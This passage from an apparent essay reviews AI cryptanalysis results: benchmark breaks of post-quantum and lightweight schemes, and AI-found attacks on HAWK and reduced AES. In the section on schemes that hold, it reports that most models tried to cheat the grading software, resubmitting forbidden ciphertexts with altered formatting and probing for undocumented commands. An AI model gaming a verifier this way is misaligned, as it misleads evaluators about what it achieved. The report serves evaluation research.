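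Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have led models to present remembered attacks as derivations, which would inflate the count of rediscoveries. The instruction also weakens the comparison between model families. GPT-5.5 did not mention the literature, which could mean that it remembered less than the Claude models or that it followed the instruction more closely.

A model's actions are better evidence than its writing of whether it recalled an attack or worked it out. The solver attack on FEAL-4 needs no knowledge of differential cryptanalysis, so GPT-5.5's success would still count as more than recall even if it had remembered the published attack perfectly. A forgery that depends on an obvious gap in the tag is harder to classify, because a model that remembered the attack would write almost the same script as one that found the gap by reading the code.

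Benkraouda and colleagues directly tested models' memory of contest flags, and a tester could adapt their method here. In a separate session, the tester could give a model only the name of a scheme and ask how to break it, without telling it to avoid recall. If the model couldn't describe the attack but later broke the scheme using its source code, that would be much stronger evidence that it had rediscovered the attack.

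### Supplying the published attack

Fluri and colleagues also reran Tier 1 with three Claude models, this time putting the paper describing the attack in the task folder. For schemes broken too early to have an attack paper, they supplied the relevant discussion from NIST's public comments.

With the paper available, Opus 4.8 broke 45 schemes, up from 36 without it. Sonnet 5 went from 37 to 40, and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. When a model could break a scheme either way, it was about 1.5 times as fast with the paper.

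The effect of reading the paper is harder to measure, because the models never opened it for close to half of the schemes they broke in this experiment. Sonnet 5 found the file for Qameleon, a lightweight scheme, but took it for "a leaked solution artifact" and chose to break the scheme from the source code instead. The standing instructions probably encouraged this, since they still told agents to work from first principles and not to search for solutions. A prompt that invited the models to read the paper might have produced larger gains.

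When the paper did help, it usually showed the model which target to attack. Without it, Opus 4.8 failed on CLAE, Triad and SIV-TEM-PHOTON-AEAD because it attempted a harder attack than necessary, when a forgery would have counted as a break. With the paper, it produced forgeries for all three. On BIG QUAKE, it had tried to undo the random errors that hide the message, which is the hard problem the designers intended. The paper helped it notice that those errors can be recomputed from a public part of the ciphertext. The paper helped Sonnet 5 in a similar way on Round2, where the model had spent its two hours trying to reduce an 801-dimensional lattice.

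Occasionally a model copied a published result. After its own search failed, Opus 4.8 took a collision from the EnRUPT paper. This counts as a success because the verifier checks only whether two different messages have the same digest, but copying requires no cryptanalysis.

Sonnet 5 did worse on the signature scheme pqsigRM when it had the paper. It had originally forged a signature within seconds, using only the public equation that checks signatures. With the paper, it tried to reproduce the published key recovery, a stronger attack than the task required. That attack takes about 4,000 queries followed by linear algebra, and the model ran out of time.

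Small differences in this experiment may be due to chance. Fluri and colleagues list RLCE-KEM among the schemes that stayed unbroken with the paper supplied, although Opus 4.8 had broken it without the paper. Gains of two or three schemes are therefore weak evidence that the paper helped, though Opus 4.8's gain of nine is stronger evidence.

### Sixteen hours instead of two

Mythos 5 benefited more from extra time than from the papers. With 16 hours per task and no paper, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes, up from 42. It broke RLCE-KEM after 3.2 hours, WalnutDSA after 3.5 and SIKE after 8.9.

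Mythos 5 broke SIKE in 8.9 hours with Castryck and Decru's attack, which it very probably remembered, because the attack has been famous in the field since 2022. Castryck and Decru's own program first took about an hour on the smallest version of SIKE, but that is only running time, whereas the 8.9 hours also include reading the source code and writing and debugging the attack. 8.9 hours is still quick for such a complicated algorithm, and the model had no published code to start from.

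SIKE is the clearest case in which the difficulty was carrying out the attack. The three Claude models identified the right attack, but none could break SIKE in two hours, even with the paper. Mythos 5 broke it without the paper when given 16 hours.

Extra time helps with more than programming, however. On the signature scheme MQDSS, a Tier 2 task, the two-hour run found an attack that would have needed 45 hours of processor time. The long run found one that finished almost instantly because it had a better way of rejecting wrong candidates. Fluri and colleagues count this as finding a tractable method for a weakness already located, but much of cryptanalysis consists of finding faster methods.

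### Is execution really the limit?

Fluri and colleagues conclude from the two experiments and the logs that models are limited on Tier 1 by their ability to implement attacks rather than their knowledge of them. According to the logs, on most of the schemes a model failed to break, it had found the right weakness and often named or derived the intended attack. It then ran out of time because it had either chosen too hard a target or handed the problem to a general solver that never finished.

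The 2025 scores from Wang and colleagues show a similar gap between knowing the facts and producing working attacks. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on AI cryptanalysis, also lists a "paper-to-hardware gap" among the obstacles agents face.

The conclusion fits Mythos 5 better than Opus 4.8. Having the papers cut Opus 4.8's failures from 13 schemes to four. With the papers, it also broke one more scheme than Mythos 5, which would be surprising if the two models differed mainly in implementation skill. Opus 4.8 could evidently write most of the attacks within two hours once it knew which one to write. Its main trouble was choosing a target, which takes judgement that neither "knowledge" nor "execution" covers. It often failed at recognition, one of the four steps for applying a template.

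Liu and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion when they gave GPT-5.1 the papers behind nine contest challenges. Both findings can be true, because a challenge built around one paper leaves few other ways to break it for a solver who doesn't know the attack, whereas a Tier 1 scheme often has several weaknesses, and a model can choose the easiest game to win. Even with the full paper, GPT-5.1 wrote unreliable code, though it had no chance to run or correct it. Both experiments therefore show that models have trouble carrying out attacks, while knowing the attack matters most when there is only one way to break a scheme.

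Tier 1 is also a poor test of whether models fail for lack of knowledge. By design, nearly all its attacks were public long before the models' training cutoffs, and many exploit familiar mistakes, so models trained on the relevant papers will seldom fail for that reason. The exception is AIMer, whose efficient attack was published too late to be in the models' training data. No model reproduced the main method from that paper, even in settings where it was the most efficient way to recover the secret.

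## What do models find when there is no published attack to remember?

CryptanalysisBench includes two kinds of target for which the models had no efficient attack to remember. The attack on AIMer appeared in May 2026, after the models' disclosed training cutoffs (all January 2026 or earlier), so Fluri and colleagues could compare the models' attacks with a human one. For nearly all Tier 2 schemes, nobody had published a practical attack.

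### AIMer: one secret, many IVs

AIMer is one of the winners of a Korean competition for post-quantum schemes. Its security depends on a function called AIM2, which computes an output from a secret and a public value, the IV. According to the *AIMer Specification*, the owner of a key draws the secret and the IV at random, then publishes the IV and AIM2's output. A signature proves that the signer knows the secret without revealing it, so anyone who can recover the secret from the output can forge signatures.

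*Magic Pot* (Biryukov, García Fernández and Udovenko, 2026) showed that AIM2 is weaker than its designers claimed. The attack is practical only under misuse, for example when an owner reuses one secret with many IVs. Each IV then gives the attacker another equation about the same secret. The benchmark tests this case by having the agent recover one hidden secret from AIM2's outputs under IVs the agent chooses. The task is harder when the agent may use fewer IVs.

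The smallest version of AIM2 works on strings of 128 bits, which one can add and multiply much like numbers, except that any string added to itself gives zero. AIM2 first computes two intermediate strings from the secret X, without using the IV. It then mixes their bits in a way that depends on the IV, which gives a string z, and outputs

Y = z⁷ + X.

Moving X to the other side and multiplying by z turns this into z⁸ = z(X + Y). This form is much easier to attack because every bit of z⁸ in this arithmetic is a sum of bits of z. The only unknown products left each multiply one bit of z by one bit of X.

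Linearization removes the products by treating each one as a new unknown. For example, suppose that a and b are bits and that, modulo 2,

a + ab = 1, b + ab = 0, a + b + ab = 1.

Writing c for ab gives three linear equations in three unknowns, and the solution is a = 1, b = 0, c = 0. The drawback is that each distinct product adds an unknown. In AIM2, the intermediate strings have 256 bits and the secret has 128, so there are 32,768 possible products. Each IV supplies 128 equations, so the simplest form of this attack needs about 256 IVs.

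Biryukov and colleagues present a direct linearization that is more efficient than the simple form. Fluri and colleagues report that it needs about 109 IVs and 23 minutes. Biryukov and colleagues' main contribution is an elimination framework that keeps the secret X as a single unknown instead of splitting it into bits. It treats the equations as linear in everything else, with coefficients that depend on X. Such a system usually has a solution only for special values of X. With ordinary numbers, for instance, the equations Xt = 6 and (X + 1)t = 8 can both hold only if 6(X + 1) = 8X, so X must be 3. The framework applies the same idea to a larger system and produces one polynomial that has the secret as a root. It takes less than a minute with 127 IVs, about an hour with 15, and about 33 hours with 11.

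### A shortcut that is not in the paper

Fluri and colleagues gave six models the task at five levels, with roughly 256, 150, 25, 15 and 11 IVs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the secret with 256 IVs but not with fewer. Claude Mythos 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 recovered it with 150 and with 25. GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 never succeeded, and no model succeeded with 15 or 11.

All the successful attacks used linearization. To manage with 25 IVs, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 combined equations in pairs so that the secret cancelled out, which Biryukov and colleagues do not do. The algebra is short. Let z′ and Y′ be the values for a second IV, so that z′⁸ = z′(X + Y′). Multiply the first equation by z′ and the second by z, and add them. The term zz′X appears twice and vanishes, leaving

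z′z⁸ + zz′⁸ = zz′(Y + Y′).

The unknowns are now the 256 intermediate bits and their pairwise products, 32,896 in all. That is about as many as before, but each pair of IVs now gives 128 equations, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of IVs. 23 IVs give 253 pairs and 32,384 equations, which is slightly too few, while 24 give 276 pairs and 35,328 equations, which is enough. This matches the requirement of about 24 IVs that Fluri and colleagues report. The secret is easy to recover once the intermediate bits are known.

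The shortcut is good evidence that models can do more than recall. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 could not have read the paper, and they used less than a quarter of the IVs that its direct linearization needs. But linearization is a standard technique, and eliminating an unknown by combining two equations is school algebra. The simple form of the known attack fails with 25 IVs, and the models changed one step to make it work, so I would call the result an adapted template.

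No model found the elimination framework at any level. Several began correctly by keeping X as a single unknown and looking for a polynomial, but the general-purpose tools they used could not handle polynomials of such high degree. GLM-5.2 came closest, because it identified this obstacle before it stopped. The framework includes a new algorithm for matrices of polynomials, which makes it the part of the paper closest to a new principle.

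This failure is easy to overstate. Three specialists published the framework at Eurocrypt, one of the field's main conferences, and few human cryptanalysts would reinvent it in an afternoon. The level with 15 IVs is a fairer test than the level with 11, which was practically impossible if the agents had the benchmark's usual two hours, because the published attack takes 33 hours there.

The results are also noisy. An attacker can ignore surplus IVs, so a model that succeeds with 25 should also succeed with 256, yet Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both failed at the easier 256-IV level. At one point, recalling the published complexities of attacks on AIM, the predecessor of AIM2, led Opus 4.7 to abandon the linearization with which Opus 4.8 succeeded. Models that wrote their own compact equation solver succeeded, while those that gave the same equations to a general package such as SageMath ran out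 of memory or time.

### Fourteen breaks at full strength

With two hours per task, each of the five models in the main test broke between 6 and 12 Tier 2 schemes at full strength. Together they broke 14 different schemes. Fluri and colleagues traced 10 of these breaks to bugs in the reference code, 2 to gaps in the specification and 2 to flaws in the design.

One of the bugs is in EMBLEM, where a routine returns an uninitialized value and the public matrix becomes all zeros. The code for the hash function Twister mixes up a count of bits and a count of words, so it skips parts of the message.

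The specification gaps are less clear-cut, because a programmer could follow the document exactly and still produce an insecure program. LIMA, a post-quantum scheme, stores whole numbers modulo a fixed number but does not require the recipient to reject numbers that are too large. If the modulus were 17 and each number took up five bits, 3 and 20 would both represent 3. In a chosen-ciphertext game, the attacker may have any ciphertext decrypted except the one they are trying to read. The attacker can rewrite that LIMA ciphertext in an equivalent form, submit it as a different one and receive the decrypted message. All five models found this attack. It doesn't weaken the lattice problem on which LIMA relies, and a stricter decoder would prevent it.

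DAGS, another post-quantum scheme, needs three independent random-looking functions. Its specification builds all three from one hash function but gives no method for keeping them independent. As a result, a program that derives several values from the same seed can leak information that the design was supposed to hide.

Checking for duplicate encodings and reused hash functions is routine in a security review, so the models applied known ideas to these schemes, much as they did with the recurring weaknesses of Tier 1.

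### SpoC and the empty message

The clearest new attack on a design is against SpoC, an authenticated encryption scheme from NIST's competition for small-device cryptography. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found a way to recover its full 128-bit key with only two queries. Earlier published attacks either worked only on versions with fewer steps or needed large amounts of data against a smaller variant.

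SpoC keeps an internal state that at first contains the key and a nonce, a value that should differ for every message. It repeatedly scrambles this state with a permutation, a fixed public function that anyone can run backwards. Running it backwards normally doesn't help an attacker, who sees only part of the state and would have to guess the rest.

A toy version has a two-digit state that starts as 46, where 4 is the nonce and 6 is the key. The permutation multiplies the state by 7, adds 3 and keeps the last two digits, so 46 becomes 325 and then 25. An attacker who sees both digits can undo this. Subtracting 3 gives 22, and multiplying by 43 reverses the multiplication by 7, because 7 × 43 = 301, which ends in 01. The last two digits of 22 × 43 = 946 are 46, so the key is 6.

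SpoC reveals its whole state because of the way it treats empty input. If both the message and the associated data are empty, the variant SpoC-128 omits a permutation at the start. As a result, the tag for an empty message depends on a state that has gone through only one permutation. The attack has three steps:

1. Ask for the encryption of an empty message. There is no ciphertext, so the answer is just a tag.
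2. Ask for the encryption of a message that is one block long. Combining the ciphertext with the known message reveals part of the state.
3. Put the two answers together to get the full state after one permutation, and run the permutation backwards to read off the key.

The attacker has to choose the nonces for both queries. Formal security definitions allow this, but a mere eavesdropper could not do it.

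The attack would work with any other invertible permutation, so the flaw is not in the permutation itself. The attack also doesn't depend on a coding error. Two models found the same two queries, which Fluri and colleagues take as a sign that the weakness is in the design and that the discovery was not luck. That is reasonable, although both are Claude models and probably share much of their training data.

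As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had published the attack before, but it rests on old ideas. Cryptographers have always known that such a scheme fails once an attacker sees the full state, and programmers learn early to test software on empty input. I would place the attack low on the scale, close to a template with new numbers, because the models' contribution was to notice that a rare case meets a familiar condition. This had apparently gone unnoticed since 2019, probably more because SpoC received little attention than because the flaw was hard to see.

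### KINDI and the false lemma

KINDI is a lattice scheme from NIST's post-quantum competition that lets two parties agree on a shared key. The sender encrypts a random value, and both sides derive the key from it. Mythos 5 recovered the recipient's secret key with a decryption-reaction attack, in which the attacker slightly alters ciphertexts and observes how decryption responds.

Lattice schemes are open to such attacks because their ciphertexts contain small errors, which decryption removes by rounding. Suppose decryption produces a number near 0 for the bit 0 and near 50 for the bit 1, and reads anything below 25 as 0. The attacker encrypts a 0, then adds 1, 2, 3 and so on to the ciphertext. If the answer first changes at 18, the error must have been 7. Because the attacker made the ciphertext, they can work out how this error depends on the secret key. For example, they might learn that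 twice one secret number plus another equals 7. Enough equations of this kind determine the key.

The standard defence is the Fujisaki–Okamoto transformation. After decrypting, the recipient encrypts the result again and rejects the ciphertext if the two versions differ. An altered ciphertext always fails this check, so the attacker learns nothing from the reaction. The check slows decryption because it adds an encryption each time.

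KINDI's designers left out the check on purpose. Their submission to NIST contained a lemma stating that only one ciphertext can lead to a given key. The lemma is false. Some small changes to a ciphertext leave the key unchanged, and Mythos 5's attack depends on them, so each successful attack is a counterexample. If the lemma were true, an altered ciphertext would always produce a different key, and the attacker could not search for the point at which the answer changes.

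The model applied a well-known method of attack to a scheme that met the method's condition. The scheme's flaw, a missing re-encryption check, is also familiar. This was harder than the attack on SpoC because there was a published but incorrect proof that the condition did not hold, and a reader who trusted it would have looked elsewhere. It is unclear whether the model deserves credit for finding the error in the proof, because an agent working from the source code could have tried the attack and seen it succeed without ever considering the proof.

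Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier publication of the flaw in KINDI either. They can't rule out that the models saw related analyses of these schemes in training, since nobody can observe that directly.

### Weaker versions of the same schemes

Most Tier 2 schemes also come in easy, medium and hard scaled-down versions. For well-studied ciphers, Fluri and colleagues cut the number of rounds, for example to four, five and six for AES. For most other schemes, they asked Opus 4.8 to propose smaller parameters, so that an attack would take about 2³⁰ to 2⁴⁰ operations on the easy version, 2⁴⁰ to 2⁶⁰ on the medium and 2⁶⁰ to 2⁸⁰ on the hard.

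| Model | Easy | Easy, by cryptanalysis | Medium | Hard | Any version, including full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 17 | 12 | 11 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 | 21 | 19 | 10 | 37 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50 | 38 | 33 | 24 | 61 |

The easy, medium and hard totals are calculated from published percentages, and each is out of about 140 schemes. The cryptanalysis column excludes wins that came from bugs, specification gaps or scaling mistakes.

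The genuine attacks are textbook methods. On ciphers that resemble AES, the models used the Square attack, which is older than the AES standard. Against four rounds of AES, the attacker has 256 texts encrypted that are identical except for one byte, which takes every possible value once. After three rounds, the 256 values in each byte position always add up to zero in the cipher's arithmetic. The attacker guesses one byte of the last round's key, undoes the last round for that byte and checks the sum. A wrong guess passes only about one time in 256, and a second set of texts exposes it. The attacker can therefore find the key's 16 bytes one by one, with 256 guesses for each, instead of searching through 2¹²⁸ keys.

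The models used standard decoding algorithms against schemes based on error-correcting codes, solved systems of equations for multivariate schemes, and searched for collisions in the hash functions. In each case, they applied a standard method to new numbers. The attacks succeed only where the parameters are too small, so they are not expected to work against full-strength versions.

Genuine attacks become rare as the difficulty rises. On the hard versions, four of the five models had about one each, and Mythos 5 had about eight, including attacks on the ciphers Speck and Twofish. Attacking a hard version should require 2⁶⁰ operations, but eight processor cores that each perform a billion operations a second can complete only about 2⁴⁶ in two hours. So either these eight attacks are much better than expected or the versions are weaker than intended.

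For the hash function FSB, the second explanation is almost certainly right. Most models broke all three reduced versions with the generalized birthday attack, a published method for finding several values that add up to zero. If a known attack finishes in time, the hard version is weaker than its label implies. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily check whether a reduced version falls in the intended range. The eight attacks may still show that Mythos 5 is better than the other models, since all five had the same targets, but they don't show that it has outdone the published literature.

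Some wins came from mistakes in the script that scaled down the schemes. When the script shortened Twister, it also shortened the loop that reads the message, so the last part of a message no longer affected the digest. Anyone could make a collision by changing that part. In Mersenne-756839, the script reduced one parameter but left a buffer that depends on it at full size. Each model had eight or nine wins of this kind, mostly on the easy versions. Finding these mistakes takes some skill at reading code, but we learn nothing about the schemes from them.

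More time helped on the reduced versions as well. With 16 hours per task instead of two, Mythos 5 broke at least one version of 75 schemes, up from 61. Counting each version separately, it broke 57 that it had not broken in the shorter runs and failed on 12 that it had. Fluri and colleagues attribute those failures to chance. For about 49 of the 57, Mythos 5 had already found the weakness in the shorter run. For the post-quantum scheme DME, for instance, it had derived a formula that reverses the encryption but had no time left to program it. The finished attack runs in seconds. The longer runs also broke nine more schemes at full strength, mostly through implementation bugs.

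### What models do when a scheme holds

Many Tier 2 schemes may have no weakness that anyone could exploit in a few hours. Unlike contest challenges, they can therefore be used to test whether a model stops when it should. The test is only partial, because the model was told that an efficient attack existed.

The models usually concluded that the full-strength scheme was secure. Most then spent their remaining time looking for a way to cheat the test software. They resubmitted forbidden ciphertexts with different capitalisation or extra spaces and looked for undocumented commands. GPT-5.5 was the most persistent and sometimes ran hundreds of automated sessions for a single idea. Opus 4.8 behaved more like a human cryptanalyst. It wrote its own copy of the scheme, checked that it matched the original byte for byte, tried a real attack and then reported that the attack had failed.

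On the reduced versions, where a practical attack was more likely to exist, the models often identified the right approach but used the wrong tool. On 18 rounds of the cipher SIMON, Opus 4.8 worked out several times that it should track differences between texts or work from both ends of the cipher towards the middle, but each time it went back to a general constraint solver, which never finished. Mythos 5 failed in the same way on four rounds of ChaCha. Finding a new attack often requires persisting with a difficult idea after a convenient one has failed, but in these logs the models tended to return to the convenient one.

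### Attacks on better-known ciphers

Outside the benchmark, researchers can give a model more time and choose targets that people have studied for longer. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that is part of an international standard. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds required 2⁹⁸ pairs of texts, too many for anyone to collect. The new attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ texts (about a billion) and runs on a desktop computer in under an hour.

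The model also recovered keys from a version of Serpent, a finalist in the competition that produced AES, with only six of the cipher's 32 rounds. Published attacks on that version required more than 2⁷⁰ pairs of texts and 2⁹⁰ decryptions. The gains were much smaller for the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, with new attacks less than ten times better than the old ones.

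The LEA result is easy to trust because the attack can be run, but the size of the improvement is harder to interpret. Cryptanalysts usually try to break as many rounds as possible, so they may have put little effort into making a 13-round attack efficient. Anthropic was still working out why some keys are harder to recover than others and how far the attack extends to 14 rounds. Both the LEA and Serpent attacks are new to the published literature, but Anthropic had not described the method behind either, so where they fall on the scale of novelty is unknown.

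## Were the attacks on HAWK and reduced AES new ideas or new uses of old ones?

In July 2026, Anthropic published the methods behind two other attacks by Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens the signature scheme HAWK, and the other speeds up an attack on AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds. The papers are detailed enough to distinguish what the model added from what it took from earlier researchers. In both cases, it added one step that specialists had not published, and nearly everything else was already known.

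### The puzzle behind HAWK

HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, in which an attacker is given two descriptions of the same grid and has to work out how to turn one into the other. HAWK uses the simplest grid, which is all points with whole-number coordinates. The owner of a key secretly picks long vectors that generate this grid and publishes only their lengths and the angles between them. An attacker who uses this information to find the grid's axes can forge signatures.

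The vectors (5, 8) and (8, 13), which generate every whole-number point in the plane, make a toy key. The public part consists of 5² + 8² = 89, 8² + 13² = 233 and 5 × 8 + 8 × 13 = 144. The attacker looks for a combination, x times the first vector plus y times the second, that has length 1. This means solving

89x² + 288xy + 233y² = 1

in whole numbers. One solution is x = 13 and y = −8, which gives the axis vector (1, 0). In two dimensions this is easy, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, has 1,024 dimensions.

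To keep keys short, HAWK builds its vectors from numbers of the form a₀ + a₁ζ + a₂ζ² + …, where the coefficients are whole numbers and ζ is a root of unity, meaning that some power of it equals 1. In HAWK-512, ζ⁵¹² is −1, so each such number has 512 coefficients, and the secret key B is a two-by-two matrix of these numbers. This structure might also help attackers. Pulles, one of the designers, told an audience that HAWK had "dodged two bullets". Cryptographers had solved a version of the problem with one such number per vector, but HAWK uses two. They had also solved versions with two, but only in number systems with a property that HAWK's lacks.

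### What a symmetry gives an attacker

A symmetry, or automorphism, of a lattice is a map that preserves lengths and sends the lattice to itself. For example, the reflection that turns (a, b) into (a, −b) is a symmetry of the plane's whole-number grid. An attacker who doesn't know where the axes are can't write this reflection down.

Suppose someone reveals the reflection anyway. In terms of the toy key's public vectors, it turns (x, y) into (129x + 208y, −80x − 129y). Any point it leaves in place satisfies 129x + 208y = x, which simplifies to 8x = −13y. The smallest nonzero integer solution is x = 13 and y = −8, which is the axis vector again, so the attacker has found a short vector by solving a linear equation. In higher dimensions, the points that stay in place form a smaller lattice, and searching it takes much less computation.

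Van Gent and Pulles, in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (2025), proved that an attacker who knew one suitable symmetry could cut the dimension of the HAWK problem at least in half, which would halve the number of security bits. The symmetries attackers could already write down were not suitable. They included multiplication by a power of ζ and a "symplectic" symmetry from Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP with symplectic automorphisms*. Nobody had shown whether an attacker could find a suitable one without first recovering the key.

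### The step that the model added

The model used the map that replaces ζ with −ζ, which flips the sign of the odd powers, so that 3 + 2ζ + 5ζ² becomes 3 − 2ζ + 5ζ². On the plain grid, this map reflects half of the axes. In terms of the public vectors, the reflection involves a matrix V, which is the product of B's inverse and a copy of B with ζ replaced by −ζ. The hard part was finding V without knowing B.

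In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (2026), Straznickas and Weis give two equations for V that use only public information. The first expresses the fact that reflecting twice changes nothing. It contains the inverse of V, which would normally make it hard to solve. But because V is a two-by-two matrix with determinant 1, its inverse has the same entries in a different order, two of them with the sign changed, so the equation is linear. The second equation, also linear, relates V to the public key and to a copy of the public key with −ζ in place of ζ.

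The whole-number solutions of both equations form a new lattice, and V is one of its shortest vectors. For HAWK-512 this lattice has 512 dimensions, half as many as the original.

The rest of the attack comes from earlier work. Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers, had published an algorithm that finds the axes of a disguised whole-number grid by searching for short vectors in only about half the grid's dimensions. In the new lattice, nearly half of the axes are longer than the others by a factor of √2, so it is not quite such a grid. Ducas's algorithm still works on it, but his proof that the algorithm finishes no longer applies, so the paper gives a new proof adapted from a later one by Bambury and Nguyen. Once the attacker has V, they can find the key using van Gent and Pulles's method.

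Ducas's algorithm was no threat to HAWK without the new lattice. Applied directly to HAWK-512, it needs searches in 513 dimensions, more than the 452 needed by an attack the designers had already allowed for. With the new lattice, it needs searches in 257 dimensions.

### Did the attack halve HAWK's strength?

Anthropic summarised the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. This refers to the exponent, so an attack that took 2²⁸⁸ operations would take about 2¹⁴⁴. The figures from Straznickas and Weis show how close the attack comes to that:

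| Version | Dimension of the largest search | Cost of one search | Whole attack, proven | Whole attack, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 → 129 | 2⁶² → 2³⁸ | not given | not given |
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2¹³² → 2⁷⁵ | 2¹⁵⁰ → 2¹⁰⁸ | 2¹⁵⁰ → 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2²⁷⁴ → 2¹⁵⁰ | 2²⁸⁸ → 2¹⁸² | 2²⁸⁸ → 2¹⁴⁷ |

The computation needed for one search is estimated with a rule of thumb, while the last two columns give logic gate counts, so the estimate can't be compared with those counts.

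The proven totals fall well short of halving because they allow for up to about 2²² searches for HAWK-512, while the designers' estimate allowed for only 2⁹. When Straznickas and Weis estimate their attack by the designers' method, the exponents fall to 54% and 51% of their old values. The attack therefore probably does roughly halve the exponents, though the paper does not prove it.

Anthropic's announcement also says that the work needed to break HAWK-256 fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The security consultant Marin Ivezic points out in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) that the paper doesn't contain that pair of numbers. The closest match in the paper is the work needed for a single search, which fell from 2⁶² to 2³⁸.

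HAWK-256 is a weakened version that the designers published as a challenge. Straznickas and Weis recovered two HAWK-256 keys, each within a few hours on a 96-core server, and the official HAWK software accepted signatures made with them. They did not attempt HAWK-512, which would take 2⁸¹ gates, still an enormous computation. The attack may yet improve, since zkSecurity's *Hawk key-recovery gets a smaller SVP* reports a later result that needs searches in only 3/8 of n dimensions instead of half, or 193 for HAWK-512.

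The HAWK team withdrew the scheme from NIST's competition on 29 July, a day after the announcement. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the team confirmed the attack before withdrawing it. Doubling the key length could repair HAWK, but efficiency was its main advantage over its competitors, and Ducas concedes that a secure version would no longer be competitive.

### How close were people to the same attack?

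The person who ran the HAWK project at Anthropic had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several agents, all running Mythos Preview, worked together in a sandbox with Python, SageMath and published papers. They reviewed the literature, derived results and tested them by experiment. The human mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checks. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage.

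One agent looked into the key idea and rejected it as infeasible, but a second agent found a way to make it work. The two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack was sound. A lone agent might well have given up, as Opus 4.7 did with linearization in one of its attempts on AIMer.

The agents were searching in a promising place. Van Gent and Pulles had shown what an attacker needed, and NIST, in its report on the second round, had asked for more analysis of HAWK's underlying problem in the number system that HAWK uses. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, van Gent says that, looking back, only one modest step was missing. Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that "the harder part is finding the right direction in the first place."

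Others were working in the same direction. Ivezic reports that Hengyi Luo posted a separate attack that GPT-5.6 had produced with little guidance. It is weaker, with searches in 385 dimensions for HAWK-512, and uses a different mathematical approach. According to Leiden University, later that same week a person reached results similar to Anthropic's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because finding an attack is easier once people know one exists.

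Matthew Green, the cryptographer who writes Cryptography Engineering, concludes that the attack on HAWK came from "a much more thorough job applying all of our known tools". The mathematics supports this. HAWK's number system has only three symmetries that undo themselves when applied twice. They replace ζ with 1/ζ, −ζ or −1/ζ. As far as Straznickas and Weis know, every earlier attack of this kind had used only 1/ζ. A researcher who tried all three would soon have reached −ζ, and −1/ζ would have worked just as well.

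Thoroughness doesn't explain everything, though. Naming the map −ζ achieves nothing by itself, because the attacker also has to see that V lies in a smaller lattice that anyone can compute, and then work out the shape of that lattice. Pulles and Ducas knew the scheme and the tools as well as anyone, yet neither had published this step more than a year after van Gent and Pulles's result.

The attack on HAWK combines existing tools (a standard map, Ducas's algorithm, and van Gent and Pulles's method) through a construction that nobody had published. It was a smaller step than Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE, which used a theorem from a field that few cryptographers followed. The main tools for the HAWK attack came from papers about HAWK's own problem, and one of those papers had described the gap.

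### How to attack seven rounds of AES

The attack on AES belongs to a family of meet-in-the-middle attacks that Demirci and Selçuk began in 2008. The attacker works forwards from the plaintext and backwards from the ciphertext and checks whether the results match in between.

AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. If 256 blocks are identical except for one byte, which takes every possible value, and they all go through four rounds, the bytes at one fixed position in the results form a list of 256 bytes. There are 2²⁰⁴⁸ conceivable lists of this kind, but Demirci and Selçuk showed that 25 bytes inside the cipher determine the whole list, so at most 2²⁰⁰ can occur.

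An attacker can compute the possible lists in advance and store them in a table. To attack seven rounds, the attacker places the four-round section in the middle and guesses the key bytes needed to undo the rounds on either side. The list computed from real ciphertexts will be in the table if the guess is right, and almost certainly won't be if the guess is wrong.

A table with 2²⁰⁰ entries is useless against a 128-bit key, which an attacker could find in 2¹²⁸ tries, so later researchers shrank it. In 2010, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir noticed that one of the unknown key bytes only changes the order of each list, so they stored the lists without their order and no longer had to guess that byte. Derbez, Fouque and Jean, in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (2013), brought the attack's complexity below 2¹⁰⁰.

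The version of the 2013 attack that the model improved requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts. These yield 2⁷² candidate pairs of texts, and each pair requires 2²⁴ guesses at the remaining key bytes. The attacker therefore has to compute and look up 2⁹⁶ lists. Each list takes about as much work as eight encryptions, so the total is about 2⁹⁹ encryptions.

### The Möbius Bridge

The model found a way to avoid guessing one more byte, on the ciphertext side. This byte is harder to remove because it is separated from the stored list by the S-box, the fixed table AES uses to replace each byte with another. But the S-box follows a formula. It replaces a byte x with 1/x, in a special arithmetic on the 256 possible bytes, and then applies a fixed scrambling step that anyone can undo.

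Let a be the value of the byte in one reference text and a + d its value in another. The precomputed table contains the differences d but not a. From the ciphertexts, the attacker can compute 1/a − 1/(a + d), because the unknown key byte is the same in both texts and cancels. Taking the reciprocal gives

1 / (1/a − 1/(a + d)) = a(a + d)/d = a² × (1/d) + a.

So the attacker can get the numbers 1/d from the table, and can use the ciphertexts to get the same numbers multiplied by a² and shifted by a, where a is unknown but the same for the whole list. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (2026), call this link the Möbius Bridge, after a classical family of functions.

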